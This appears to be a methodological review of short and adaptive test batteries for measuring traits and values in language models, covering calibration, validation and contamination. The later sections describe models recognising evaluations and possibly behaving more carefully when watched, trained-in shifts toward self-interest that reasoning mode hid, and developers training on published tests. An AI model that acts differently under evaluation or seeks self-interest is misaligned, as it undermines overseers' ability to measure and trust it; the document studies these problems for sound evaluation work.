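Li and colleagues compared ATLAS with tinyBenchmarks and metabench, using results from more than 3,000 models on a public leaderboard. They report that ATLAS needed up to 90% fewer questions. On HellaSwag, a 5,600-question test of common-sense reasoning, it used 41 on average. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the whole question bank by an average of 0.157, on a scale where models range from about −3 to 3. The error was 0.240 with 100 random questions and 0.198 with the 97 from tinyBenchmarks. One of the two metabench subsets, with 58 questions, had an error of 1.570, which would make it useless for most comparisons.

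The advantage is smaller for predicting the percentage of questions a model gets right. ATLAS was off by 2.0 percentage points on HellaSwag, compared with 2.4 for 100 random questions and 1.9 for tinyBenchmarks. It still used fewer than half as many questions.

ATLAS also seems to underestimate its error on HellaSwag. It stopped when the estimated standard error reached 0.1, which should correspond to an average error of about 0.08 if the errors are normally distributed, but the actual average was twice that. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the average error was only 0.064 with 48 questions. Testers should therefore check the reported precision against the full test before relying on it.

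Truong and colleagues found that adaptive testing needed on average 53% fewer questions than random selection, and at most 86% fewer, to reach a reliability of .95. The 200 respondents were simulated and their answers followed the response model exactly, so the savings with real language models may well be smaller. On AIR-Bench, a safety test, the program reached the target with 31 questions when it could choose from 5,236, but never reached it with the same budget when it had a much smaller pool.

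### Following a model through training

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) studied a problem similar to that of the developer with 40 checkpoints. They tested six models, using 61 to 94 checkpoints of each saved during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They used 102 other models for calibration.

The table shows results for 10 and 100 questions per test. The middle method picks questions at random but scores the answers using item difficulty and discrimination. Rank error is the difference between a model's predicted and actual rank on a second test of the same ability. Jumpiness is how much the score moves up and down between checkpoints, relative to its overall change.

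| Method | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 100 questions | Jumpiness, 10 questions | Jumpiness, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, average score | 20.0 | 16.9 | 29.0 | 19.8 |
| Random questions, scored with item statistics | 14.1 | 10.6 | 18.2 | 17.8 |
| Adaptive questions, scored with item statistics | 10.1 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 6.1 |

More than half of the improvement in rank error comes from better scoring, which a fixed form could also use. Adaptive selection matters more for a smooth training curve, especially with 100 questions. The fixed tinyBenchmarks subset produced a jumpier curve than random questions did, with a jumpiness of 30.5 for 100 questions. Other researchers had already criticised such methods for making training curves noisier. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed the problem but traced it to the fixed selection of questions.

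This is a weaker argument for adaptive tests of traits, because a model's ability changes enormously during pretraining, while a trait may barely change. Suppose a fixed battery has ten scenarios, each with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty at the model's starting level. By the information formula, its standard error is 0.32. If the model's trait level then shifts by half a standard deviation, the error rises only to 0.36. An adaptive test could keep it at 0.32, but that gain hardly justifies the added complexity. If the trait shifted by three standard deviations, however, the fixed battery would be almost useless.

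### When new models differ from old ones

A short test may fail on the models it is meant for, because they weren't in the calibration sample. Li and colleagues checked this on ARC, a test of science questions. With a random split of models, the average error in estimated ability was 0.084. It rose only to 0.091 when they withheld all 321 models of the Mixtral family from calibration, but to 0.126, or 50% more, when they calibrated on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones. Public leaderboards probably contain many variants of the same few models, so the error for a new kind of model could be larger than in either case.

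Balkır and colleagues provide a harder test, and their scores include ratings from a judge model. In the main experiment, they ranked groups of four models left out of calibration, using a budget equivalent to about 20 items per model. They measured accuracy with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The adaptive method averaged .75, a fixed subset .71 and random items .62. The adaptive method therefore ordered about 88% of pairs correctly and the fixed subset about 86%. The adaptive method and the fixed subset each did best on four of the nine combinations of dataset and scoring method.

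The difference grew when they calibrated on OpenAI, Llama and Gemini models and then ranked three models from other families. The fixed subset ranked them perfectly on five of the nine combinations, but its tau was −.27 and −.33 on the two that used TruthfulQA. The researchers describe this as roughly the reverse of the true order. With three models, a tau of −.33 means that two of the three pairs were wrong, so a single experiment of this size is weak evidence of how often such failures happen. Nothing in the fixed subset's results showed that these rankings were wrong, which is a more general problem. The adaptive method scored .57 and .87 on the same two combinations, and averaged .76 across all nine, compared with .63 for the fixed subset.

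Models that score beyond the range of the calibration sample cause a different problem. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions no calibration model can answer all get the same maximum difficulty. A stronger new model soon reaches those questions, and the test has no way to rank them by difficulty. The same would happen with a model more extraverted than any in the calibration sample, so the builder has to keep adding new models to the sample.

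Other researchers are trying to estimate when a prediction will fail. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) estimates how reliable a predicted score is from the features of benchmarks and models and the disagreement between several prediction methods. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) describes a method for predicting scores from stored responses from other models and as few as one or eight new responses per test. Such methods might reduce the number of responses a trait battery needs, but they also rely on new models resembling old ones in some way.

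### An adaptive test of values

*Raising the Bar*, first released in 2024, applied adaptive testing to social bias, ethics and toxicity in eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. In each of ten rounds, its method, GETA, estimates how well a model conforms to human values, and a smaller language model writes new questions of matching difficulty. GETA measures the questions' actual difficulty from all eight models' answers and uses the questions closest to the target. It trains the smaller model on questions that were far from the target. The whole test takes about 150 questions.

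The paper reports a validity of .89 against public safety leaderboards, but it rescales correlations to run from 0 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, the ordinary correlation is about .78, and with eight models its 95% interval would run from .17 to .96. Writing new questions seems to have added little, because the validity was still .86 when the method selected questions from a fixed pool. It fell to .43 when the researchers replaced their method of estimating item statistics with a more common one.

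Rankings depended heavily on the method. The smaller Llama 2 model came last on social bias in a fixed test but first in GETA, an adaptive test. On ethics, GPT-4 came first in both tests but last in another adaptive test. The models are now old, but relying on one method is still risky, because anyone who did so here would have had no reason to doubt the ranking.

*AdAEM* later went further in generating questions, and dropped the idea that a reply is either correct or incorrect.

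### Adaptive personality tests for people

Personality tests for people show that adaptive testing doesn't require questions with correct answers. Montgomery and Rossiter's *So many questions, so little time* uses a version of item response theory for agreement scales. For each unused question, the program predicts how likely each answer is and how uncertain the trait estimate would be after that answer. It then asks the question expected to leave the estimate least uncertain.

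The method was tested on recorded answers to long inventories, with the full-inventory score treated as the true score. The measured benefit is better accuracy with the same number of questions, rather than a shorter test. The table compares the error of each short test with that of an equal number of randomly chosen questions.

| Inventory | Questions in full and short tests | Published short form | Adaptive test |
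|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 40 and 16 | 30% less error | 51% less error |
| Machiavellianism | 20 and 5 | 15% more error | 8.5% less error |
| Empathizing | 40 and 15 | 54% more error | 60% less error |

Two of the published short forms did worse than randomly chosen questions, so this result partly reflects how poor some fixed forms are. A fixed form chosen with the same item statistics would have been a fairer comparison, and might have performed much closer to the adaptive test, as it did in Balkır and colleagues' main experiment.

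In a later experiment, Montgomery and Rossiter randomly assigned 1,335 people to fixed or adaptive tests of two to five questions. The adaptive tests' advantage ranged from 0.2 to 13.3 percentage points, again relative to the error with random questions. Very short tests benefit less from adaptation because a program can't learn much about a respondent from one or two answers.

An adaptive test can also be simple to run. Montgomery and Rossiter worked out every possible path in advance for a four-question test in a 2016 American election survey. Each question had six possible responses, including no answer, so the test fitted into a table of 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 rows. Someone testing language models could publish a similar table so that others could check why a model received each scenario.

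### What carries over to traits

The mathematics of ability tests also works for behavioural scenarios, as long as the tester can say which reply shows more of the trait. But models differ much less on personality inventories than on ability tests, where some score near chance and others answer almost everything correctly. Zierahn and colleagues found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance on personality inventories.

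Such a small spread lowers the reliability of any short test, and adaptive selection can't solve this if the scenarios are already about as informative as possible. The tester would need to add scenarios or accept that many models are tied.

Balkır and colleagues' program can report ties. On judge-scored TruthfulQA answers, it left 79% of pairs tied after about 23 items per model, although the full test could separate more than half of them. When it did rank a pair, the order was right 98% of the time. For a trait on which models hardly differ, a result with many ties would be more useful than a confident ranking.

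Measuring several traits is harder still. Ten scenarios split across five traits leave two per trait, so a program that treats the traits separately can adapt only the second scenario for each. Estimating the traits together requires more calibration data. Li and colleagues attribute the very poor fit of tinyBenchmarks' statistical model to its attempt to estimate up to 15 traits from 395 models. Estimating five traits from 25 models would leave even fewer models per trait.

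An adaptive test also has to balance forward-keyed and reverse-keyed scenarios for each model. Otherwise, the program might give one model mostly forward-keyed scenarios and another mostly reverse-keyed ones. If both models simply tend to agree with users, the first would look more extraverted than the second. Quotas would prevent this but leave the program fewer scenarios to choose from.

Scoring also differs. A program can mark a multiple-choice maths answer immediately, but a judge must score a free-text reply before the program can choose the next scenario. Human raters are too slow for this, and a judge model's mistakes would affect which scenarios come next as well as the score. Balkır and colleagues recommend a judge from a different family than the models under test. With a fixed battery, the tester can collect all the replies first and have people rate some of them later.

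A fixed battery is better for the developer with 40 checkpoints. Every checkpoint answers the same scenarios, so some of the scenarios' peculiarities cancel out when the checkpoints are compared, and the model's trait level probably won't change enough for adaptive selection to help much. An adaptive test makes more sense with a large pool of scenarios and a wide range of models, particularly if the tester cares about one trait and expects developers to train on any published set.

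### The nearest thing to a validated short battery

Nobody appears to have published a short battery of behavioural scenarios for language models and validated it against a full one. Researchers have given models full-length tests. Meyer and colleagues, for example, used a 300-item personality inventory and 24 risk questionnaires and tasks, but they didn't develop a short form of either.

*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a proper short form, cut from 13 items to six with Yarkoni's genetic algorithm. The two versions correlated at .96 in a sample of 777. But people answer it about an AI system, so it measures their opinion of the system, not its behavior. The developers also chose the items and calculated the correlation in the same sample, and both scores include the six items. Even if all 13 items were unrelated, the two totals would correlate at √(6/13)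 = .68.

The 31 questions from AIR-Bench come closer in one respect, because they concern how models behave when safety is at stake. Truong and colleagues used the full test to compare four versions of GPT-3.5, whose scores ranged from −0.63 to 0.99, so a test like this can detect large differences between versions of a model. However, the evidence that 31 questions are enough comes from simulated respondents.

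The most promising starting point is probably STAR, the set of 2,262 checked scenarios from Taubenfeld and colleagues, who already have 20 replies to each scenario from 25 models. Without collecting new replies, a researcher could use those from some of the models to choose ten scenarios, then test how well those ten predict the other models' scores on the remaining 2,252.

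## How to validate a short battery on new models

A battery of ten scenarios picked from STAR will look good on the models used to pick them, but it may fail on other models or rank models in an order unrelated to how they treat users. The table lists six checks in the order a builder should make them.

| Step | Sign of a pass | Sign of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the scenarios, key, prompts, settings and pass marks | A second person gets the same scores from the written instructions | Somebody changes a scenario or the key after seeing the new results |
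| 2. Test models and whole developer families left out of selection | The battery agrees with the unused scenarios nearly as well as before | Agreement collapses, or depends on one family |
| 3. Give the short and full forms in separate runs | Agreement stays high when the two scores share no replies or scenarios | Agreement was high only because they did |
| 4. Compare scores with independently rated behaviour | People who don't know the scores see the same differences | Only another questionnaire or a judge model agrees |
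| 5. Repeat with reworded scenarios and other system prompts | Models keep roughly the same order, or a change in one model keeps its size | Rewording moves scores as much as switching models does |
| 6. Retest after model updates | Scores stay put for an unchanged model and move for a changed one | An unchanged model seems to have changed |

Freezing the battery comes first because every later adjustment requires new test models. If a builder replaces two scenarios that did badly on the test models, for example, those models become part of the calibration sample and can no longer be used to validate the revised battery.

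In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wanted to detect whether further training changes a model's tendencies, such as its readiness to turn down extra resources or influence. After a preliminary run on seven tendencies, he kept the two that had shifted most clearly and, as a precaution, wrote new scenarios for them. Training on harmful advice had lowered the share of acceptable answers about self-interest by about 18 percentage points on the old scenarios, but lowered it by 12 points on the new ones. The first estimate was imprecise, so the difference could be due to chance, but some shrinkage is normal when a researcher follows up the largest effects.

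### Luck in a small calibration sample

If a builder tests 300 scenarios on 25 models whose trait levels are known from human ratings, the ten scenarios that correlate best with the trait will have an average correlation of about .45, even if all 300 are unrelated to it. In a sample of 25, correlations between unrelated measures vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√24 = .204. The ten best scenarios are the top 3.3% of the pool, and the top 3.3% of a normal distribution averages 2.23 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 2.23 × .204 = .45.

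Their total score looks better still. Scenarios that each correlate at .45 with the ratings will correlate with one another at about .45² = .20 in the same sample, so the ten-scenario score correlates with the ratings at about

$$\frac{10 \times .45}{\sqrt{10 + 90 \times .20}} = .85$$

If the scenarios are all useless, their expected correlation on the next 25 models is zero. A real pool contains some good scenarios, so the drop would be smaller, but a builder who sees .85 in the calibration sample can't tell how much of it is luck. Adding models to that sample helps slowly. With 56 models, the ten best useless scenarios would still correlate at about .30 on average, and with 100 models at about .22.

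The builder has to set some models aside before choosing the scenarios, then score those models on the finished battery. Splitting the models in half afterward doesn't help, because both halves influenced the choice. With few models, the builder can repeat the whole selection once for each developer family, leaving out a different family each time. This makes good use of the data, but each round may choose different scenarios, so it tests the selection procedure, and the final battery still has to be tested on new models.

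### Why relatives count for less

Meyer and colleagues counted different sizes of one model as separate respondents because each is a distinct trained system. That is reasonable for describing the models, but less so for treating each as independent evidence, because a scenario that happens to suit one Llama model will probably suit the others, which had similar training.

The overlap can be large even between model families. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models classified the same software packages, and their combined votes carried about as much information as 1.6 independent votes. In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) found that models cluster on personality tests according to their family and fine-tuning.

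The usual correction is the design effect, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives as

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of members in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between members. The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by *D*. When the statistic is itself a correlation between two measures, ρ is roughly the product of the within-family correlations on the two measures. As an invented example, suppose there are 56 models from 14 families of four, and relatives correlate at .7 on both the battery and the human ratings. Then ρ is .49, *D* is 1 + 3 × .49 = 2.47, and the effective sample size is about 23.

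Near-copies of models are the easiest to deal with. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, chose 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at .8 or more. A builder should also leave out each model family in turn, because a result can depend on a single developer's models. When Contreras did this with his 17 developers, nearly all items stayed on their original scales. But without OpenAI's four models, the verbosity scale's similarity to its original version was only .61, on an index where 1 means identical and he counted .95 as equivalent.

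### What a small panel can settle

Even with fully independent models, a correlation from a small panel is a rough estimate. The table gives the 95% interval around an observed correlation of .40, using Fisher's transformation.

| Independent models | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 12 | −.23 to .79 |
| 25 | .01 to .69 |
| 56 | .15 to .60 |
| 100 | .22 to .55 |

Testing 25 models leaves open whether the battery is almost useless or rather good, while testing 56 shows only that it is probably not useless. If the 56 models provide only as much information as 23 unrelated ones, the interval runs from about −.02 to .70, which is no better than testing 25 unrelated models.

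Collecting more replies from the same models doesn't solve this. Replies to the same prompt resemble one another, which also makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy in Gemini models, reports this problem more openly than most papers do. Its 8,830 replies came from 350 prompts, each used with eight model variants and three sets of instructions. The design effect was 5.15, so the replies held about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and the published intervals should have been about 2.3 times as wide.

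*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) sensibly concludes that when a panel has only a few independent groups of models, researchers should treat the results as descriptions of those models and generalise over items instead. A battery builder who tests 25 models can report how they compare, but shouldn't promise that the battery will rank a 26th correctly.

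Step 4 needs human raters because a judge model can share the errors of the models it rates. On one of Contreras's scales, self-reports correlated at .53 with judge models' ratings of behaviour but only .18 with human ratings.

### Models pushed towards a trait

A known-groups test gives the battery to groups expected to differ on a trait. A psychologist might compare salespeople with archivists on extraversion, for example. With models, the battery's builder can create the groups by prompting or training copies of one model towards the trait, or by altering their internal activations (steering). These copies should score higher on the trait than unmodified ones.

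Testing the battery on models deliberately made to differ on a trait adds evidence that a panel of default models can't, because the builder knows the direction of the difference and can control its size. Blas and colleagues steered models up and down on each Big Five trait and scored their replies to open-ended scenarios from 1 to 5. Across 13 models, copies steered up and down differed by 1.5 to 3.3 points out of a possible 4. When the researchers raised the steering strength in equal steps, a straight line explained at least 85% of the variation in the target trait's score in 89% of cases. A steady rise is better evidence than a single difference between two groups, which many things could cause.

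The other traits' scores also moved. Their absolute correlations with the target trait's score averaged about .4 in Qwen3-8B and .7 in Gemma 3 12B, although the target usually moved most. A known-groups test should therefore include scales for neighbouring traits. If a push towards extraversion raises agreeableness just as much, the battery may be measuring general friendliness.

Vasiliuk and colleagues prompted models to play 100 characters while answering a 567-statement clinical inventory, then added descriptions meant to raise or lower scores on particular scales. Scores from large instruction-tuned models moved in the expected direction 95–100% of the time, and the researchers took this as confirmation that the inventory is valid for language models. This conclusion is too strong because the result, like those of other persona studies, could just reflect how well the models follow instructions.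 For example, the description for raising depression has the character judge its own prospects negatively, and items on a depression scale cover much the same thing.

A questionnaire can also miss an induced personality change that people notice. In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) compared several ways of giving a model a chosen Big Five profile. They had pairs of simulated speakers talk for ten turns, then asked people which speaker showed more of a trait. The table gives some results for Llama 3 8B. People guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. The questionnaire column shows the correlation between the intended trait level and the score on the TIPI and BFI-2, with the items asked in a conversational style.

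| Method | Questionnaire correlation | People who chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | .45 | 78.5% |
| Numbers in the prompt | .93 | 73.3% |
| Cho and colleagues' training method | .99 | 78.7% |

People recognised the steered speakers about as often as the trained ones, yet steering barely changed the questionnaire scores. A scenario battery with the same gap would rightly fail the known-groups test. The steered conversations also sounded very unnatural, so this isn't a recommendation to use steering.

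Passing a known-groups test is weaker evidence than failing one. As with personas, deliberately changing a model can shift its scores many times more than ordinary models differ from each other, so a battery can pass even if its scores for 25 default chatbots differ only by noise. However, the test is close to the real task for a developer who only wants to notice when training has changed one model.

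### Detecting a change in one model

Kaplan's study is the best guide to validating a short battery on new models. His batteries for self-interest and for accepting human oversight have 30 questions each, and he asked every question in six wordings. He treated each question, rather than each wording, as an independent unit because all six wordings share the question's peculiarities.

One validation began with a null test, which compared two sets of replies from the same unchanged model. Self-interest scores differed significantly in two of 40 combinations of model and settings, as expected with a 5% false-positive rate. A battery that fails this test will too often report differences where none exist, however good its scenarios are.

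Next, he trained copies of two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. He compared each copy with one trained only on correct answers. This comparison matters because harmless training can also change a model. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on correct medical advice.

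Such a test needs a change of at least about 2.8 standard errors to detect it 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. For self-interest, that minimum was about 3 points when a model gave the acceptable answer 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points when answers varied more. Halving it takes four times as many questions. Most of the noise came from the models' own variation and only 2–16% from the judge, so Kaplan recommends adding questions before paying for a better judge.

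The most important result is about reasoning, the text some models write before they answer. The table shows how much Qwen's share of acceptable self-interest answers fell.

| Harmful share of training | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 50% | 0.9 points | 15.0 points |
| 75% | 1.2 points | 30.4 points |
| 100% | 12.1 points | 42.9 points |

A tester who left reasoning on would have judged the 75% copy unchanged. Both models are small, and Kaplan doesn't know whether reasoning hides changes as much in larger ones, but testing with reasoning on and off takes little extra effort. Even with identical settings, scores for the unmodified Qwen varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, so a retest after an update should include the old version again, on the same server, if the developer still has it.

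### Threats that grow with use

A published battery gets worse over time, partly because its scenarios enter training data, as older questionnaires have. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used inventories. The models could recall items accurately, apply the scoring rules, and adjust their answers to reach a requested score.

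Developers may also train on the battery, either deliberately or by using data that resembles it. As part of their method, Cho and colleagues trained models to give the right answers on the BFI and a 120-item IPIP inventory. Scores on the held-out TIPI and BFI-2 then correlated with the intended trait levels at .97 to .99 in three models. Keeping the questions secret therefore protects against memorised answers, but not against a model that has learned to fill in questionnaires of that kind. In this case the questionnaire training also changed behaviour, since judge models identified the more extreme speaker 75% of the time with it and 51% without it. A developer who wanted only good scores would have no reason to ensure that behaviour changed too, so the battery's builder needs behaviour ratings to check whether it did.

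Errors in a benchmark's answer key can reveal that a model has learned the test. Land and Bikel looked for wrong keys in seven benchmarks and checked which models agreed with them. One reward model, a type that scores other models' answers, matched the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. They suggest that the cause is contamination or too much tuning to the benchmark, but can't tell which. In a trait battery, the equivalent warning sign would be a model that scores as expected on the published scenarios but quite differently on unpublished ones about the same facets.

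#### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 of them from evaluations, and asked whether each came from an evaluation or real use. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score .50. Scores ranged from .76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to .89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three companies' families, the newest model tested did best, and even newer models are already in use. Because the researchers asked directly, models probably detect tests less often when nobody asks.

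Test recognition is a particular problem when comparing checkpoints because it can change during training. The same paper cites a report by Anthropic that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. If a model behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, such a rise could look like a change in a trait. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

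Recognizing a test doesn't always affect a model's answers. Two judge models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for looking like a test, but answers to the most test-like self-interest questions changed no more or less than answers to the others. In one condition, the models he tested mentioned being tested in 75% of their responses, but their answers didn't shift. He still can't rule out an effect, since nearly all his questions looked like tests.

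A builder can make scenarios look less like tests by writing them as real users write, without an instruction to choose exactly one action in two sentences. The builder can then mix the scenarios with real messages and ask the tested model, in a separate conversation, to tell them apart. The result can be published beside the trait scores, as *EvalDetectBench* recommends for safety tests. If the most and least test-like scenarios give different scores, the battery isn't ready.

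#### Scenarios that stop working

New models may also all start giving the same reply to a scenario. Land and Bikel had to drop 8% of nearly 21,000 benchmark items because every text-generating model chose the same answer. Losing even a few scenarios lowers the reliability of a short battery. In the earlier example, ten average scenarios with 20 runs each had a reliability of .69, which falls to .61 if three of them stop separating models.

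#### Parallel forms and recalibration

Parallel forms deal with several of these problems. The builder pairs scenarios that match in facet, key and difficulty, randomly assigns one of each pair to form A and the other to form B, and gives both forms to the same models to check that the scores agree. The builder can then publish form A and keep form B private. If older models score the same on both forms but a new model scores much higher on A, the new model was probably trained on A. Anyone who tests a commercial model on form B sends its scenarios to the developer, so the builder also needs a reserve of unused scenarios.

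The builder should recalibrate the battery on a schedule, such as twice a year and whenever a major model family gets a new generation. Each time, the builder runs the whole pool on the new models, retires scenarios that get the same reply from nearly all of them, and replaces these from the reserve. Some old scenarios have to stay in the new version, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a lower average means that models have changed or that the new scenarios are harder.

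### What to report

A published battery should come with the following information.

- The trait, its facets, and the intended use: ranking models, flagging a change in one model, or both
- The size of the pool, the selection rules, and the models and families in the calibration sample
- Each model's version, host, system prompt, temperature and reasoning setting, with the test dates
- The number of runs, the scoring instructions, and how often the judge agrees with people
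- The correlation with unused scenarios in new families, with an interval that allows for related models
- The correlation with human-rated behaviour, and the reliability of those ratings
- The effect of rewording and of other system prompts
- The result of the null test and the smallest change the battery can detect
- Known-groups results at each strength, including scores on neighbouring traits
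- Refusals, and the share of scenarios on which all models reply alike
- How well models recognise the scenarios as tests
- Which scenarios are public, and the date of the next recalibration

### From 300 scenarios to 20

The results in this example are invented. The developer with 40 checkpoints wants to measure extraversion in advice and has 300 scenarios that three readers have checked, along with 40 models from 16 companies to test them on. The developer sets aside 12 models from five companies and uses the other 28 to select scenarios.

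The developer writes down the pass marks first. To rank models, the battery must correlate with the unused scenarios on the new models, with the lower end of the interval above .50. It must also correlate with human ratings, with the lower end above zero. To flag a change in one model, it must detect a change that people can also see in ordinary replies.

The developer runs the whole pool of 300 scenarios four times on each of 28 models, which takes 300 × 28 × 4 = 33,600 replies. On 180 scenarios, the models don't differ by more than run-to-run noise, so the developer drops them. Greedy selection under quotas picks 20 of the other 120, half of them forward-keyed, with six or seven from each of three facets. In the calibration sample, the average score on these 20 correlates at .93 with the average score on the 280 unused scenarios. The developer then freezes the battery.

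The 12 new models then answer the 20 scenarios in one set of runs and the 280 in another. The two sets of scores correlate at .71, with an interval from .23 to .91. People who don't know the scores read ordinary replies from the same models and rate how outgoing the advice is. Their ratings correlate with the battery scores at .35, with an interval from −.28 to .77. Both results miss their pass marks. The intervals are, if anything, too narrow, because they treat the 12 models as independent. The battery may rank models well, but the developer doesn't have adequate evidence that it does.

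For the second use, the developer trains three copies of one checkpoint on advice that is outgoing in 25%, 50% or 100% of examples, and a comparison copy on neutral advice. With ten runs per scenario and reasoning off, the three copies score .04, .15 and .29 above the comparison copy. The difference has a standard deviation of about .20 across scenarios, so its average over 20 scenarios has a standard error of .20/√20 = .045. A difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 × .045 = .09, and the battery detects a true change of 2.8 × .045 = .13 about 80% of the time. It therefore distinguishes the 50% and 100% copies from the comparison copy, but not the 25% copy.

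All but one of the other checks go well. Two sets of runs from one unchanged checkpoint differ by .02. The 50% copy still scores .13 above the comparison copy when the developer rewords the scenarios, and .12 above it under a different system prompt. People who compare 100 pairs of ordinary replies pick the 50% copy as more outgoing 70 times, with an interval from 61 to 79. With reasoning on, the difference in scores between the two copies shrinks to .05, which is too small for the battery to detect.

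If training changes a model's responses to single scenarios but not the trait, comparing 39 later checkpoints with the first will produce about 39 × .05 = 2 false alarms. The developer therefore requires a flagged checkpoint to also show a significant change in the same direction on a parallel form, which reduces the expected number of false alarms to about 39 × .05 × .025 = 0.05.

The developer decides to use the battery to flag changes in this one model with reasoning off, as in the product, but not to rank models. People will read ordinary replies from any flagged checkpoint before anyone acts on the result. A checkpoint without a flag may still have changed by less than about .13. Testing all 40 checkpoints takes 20 × 10 × 40 = 8,000 replies on the main form, compared with 120,000 for the full pool.
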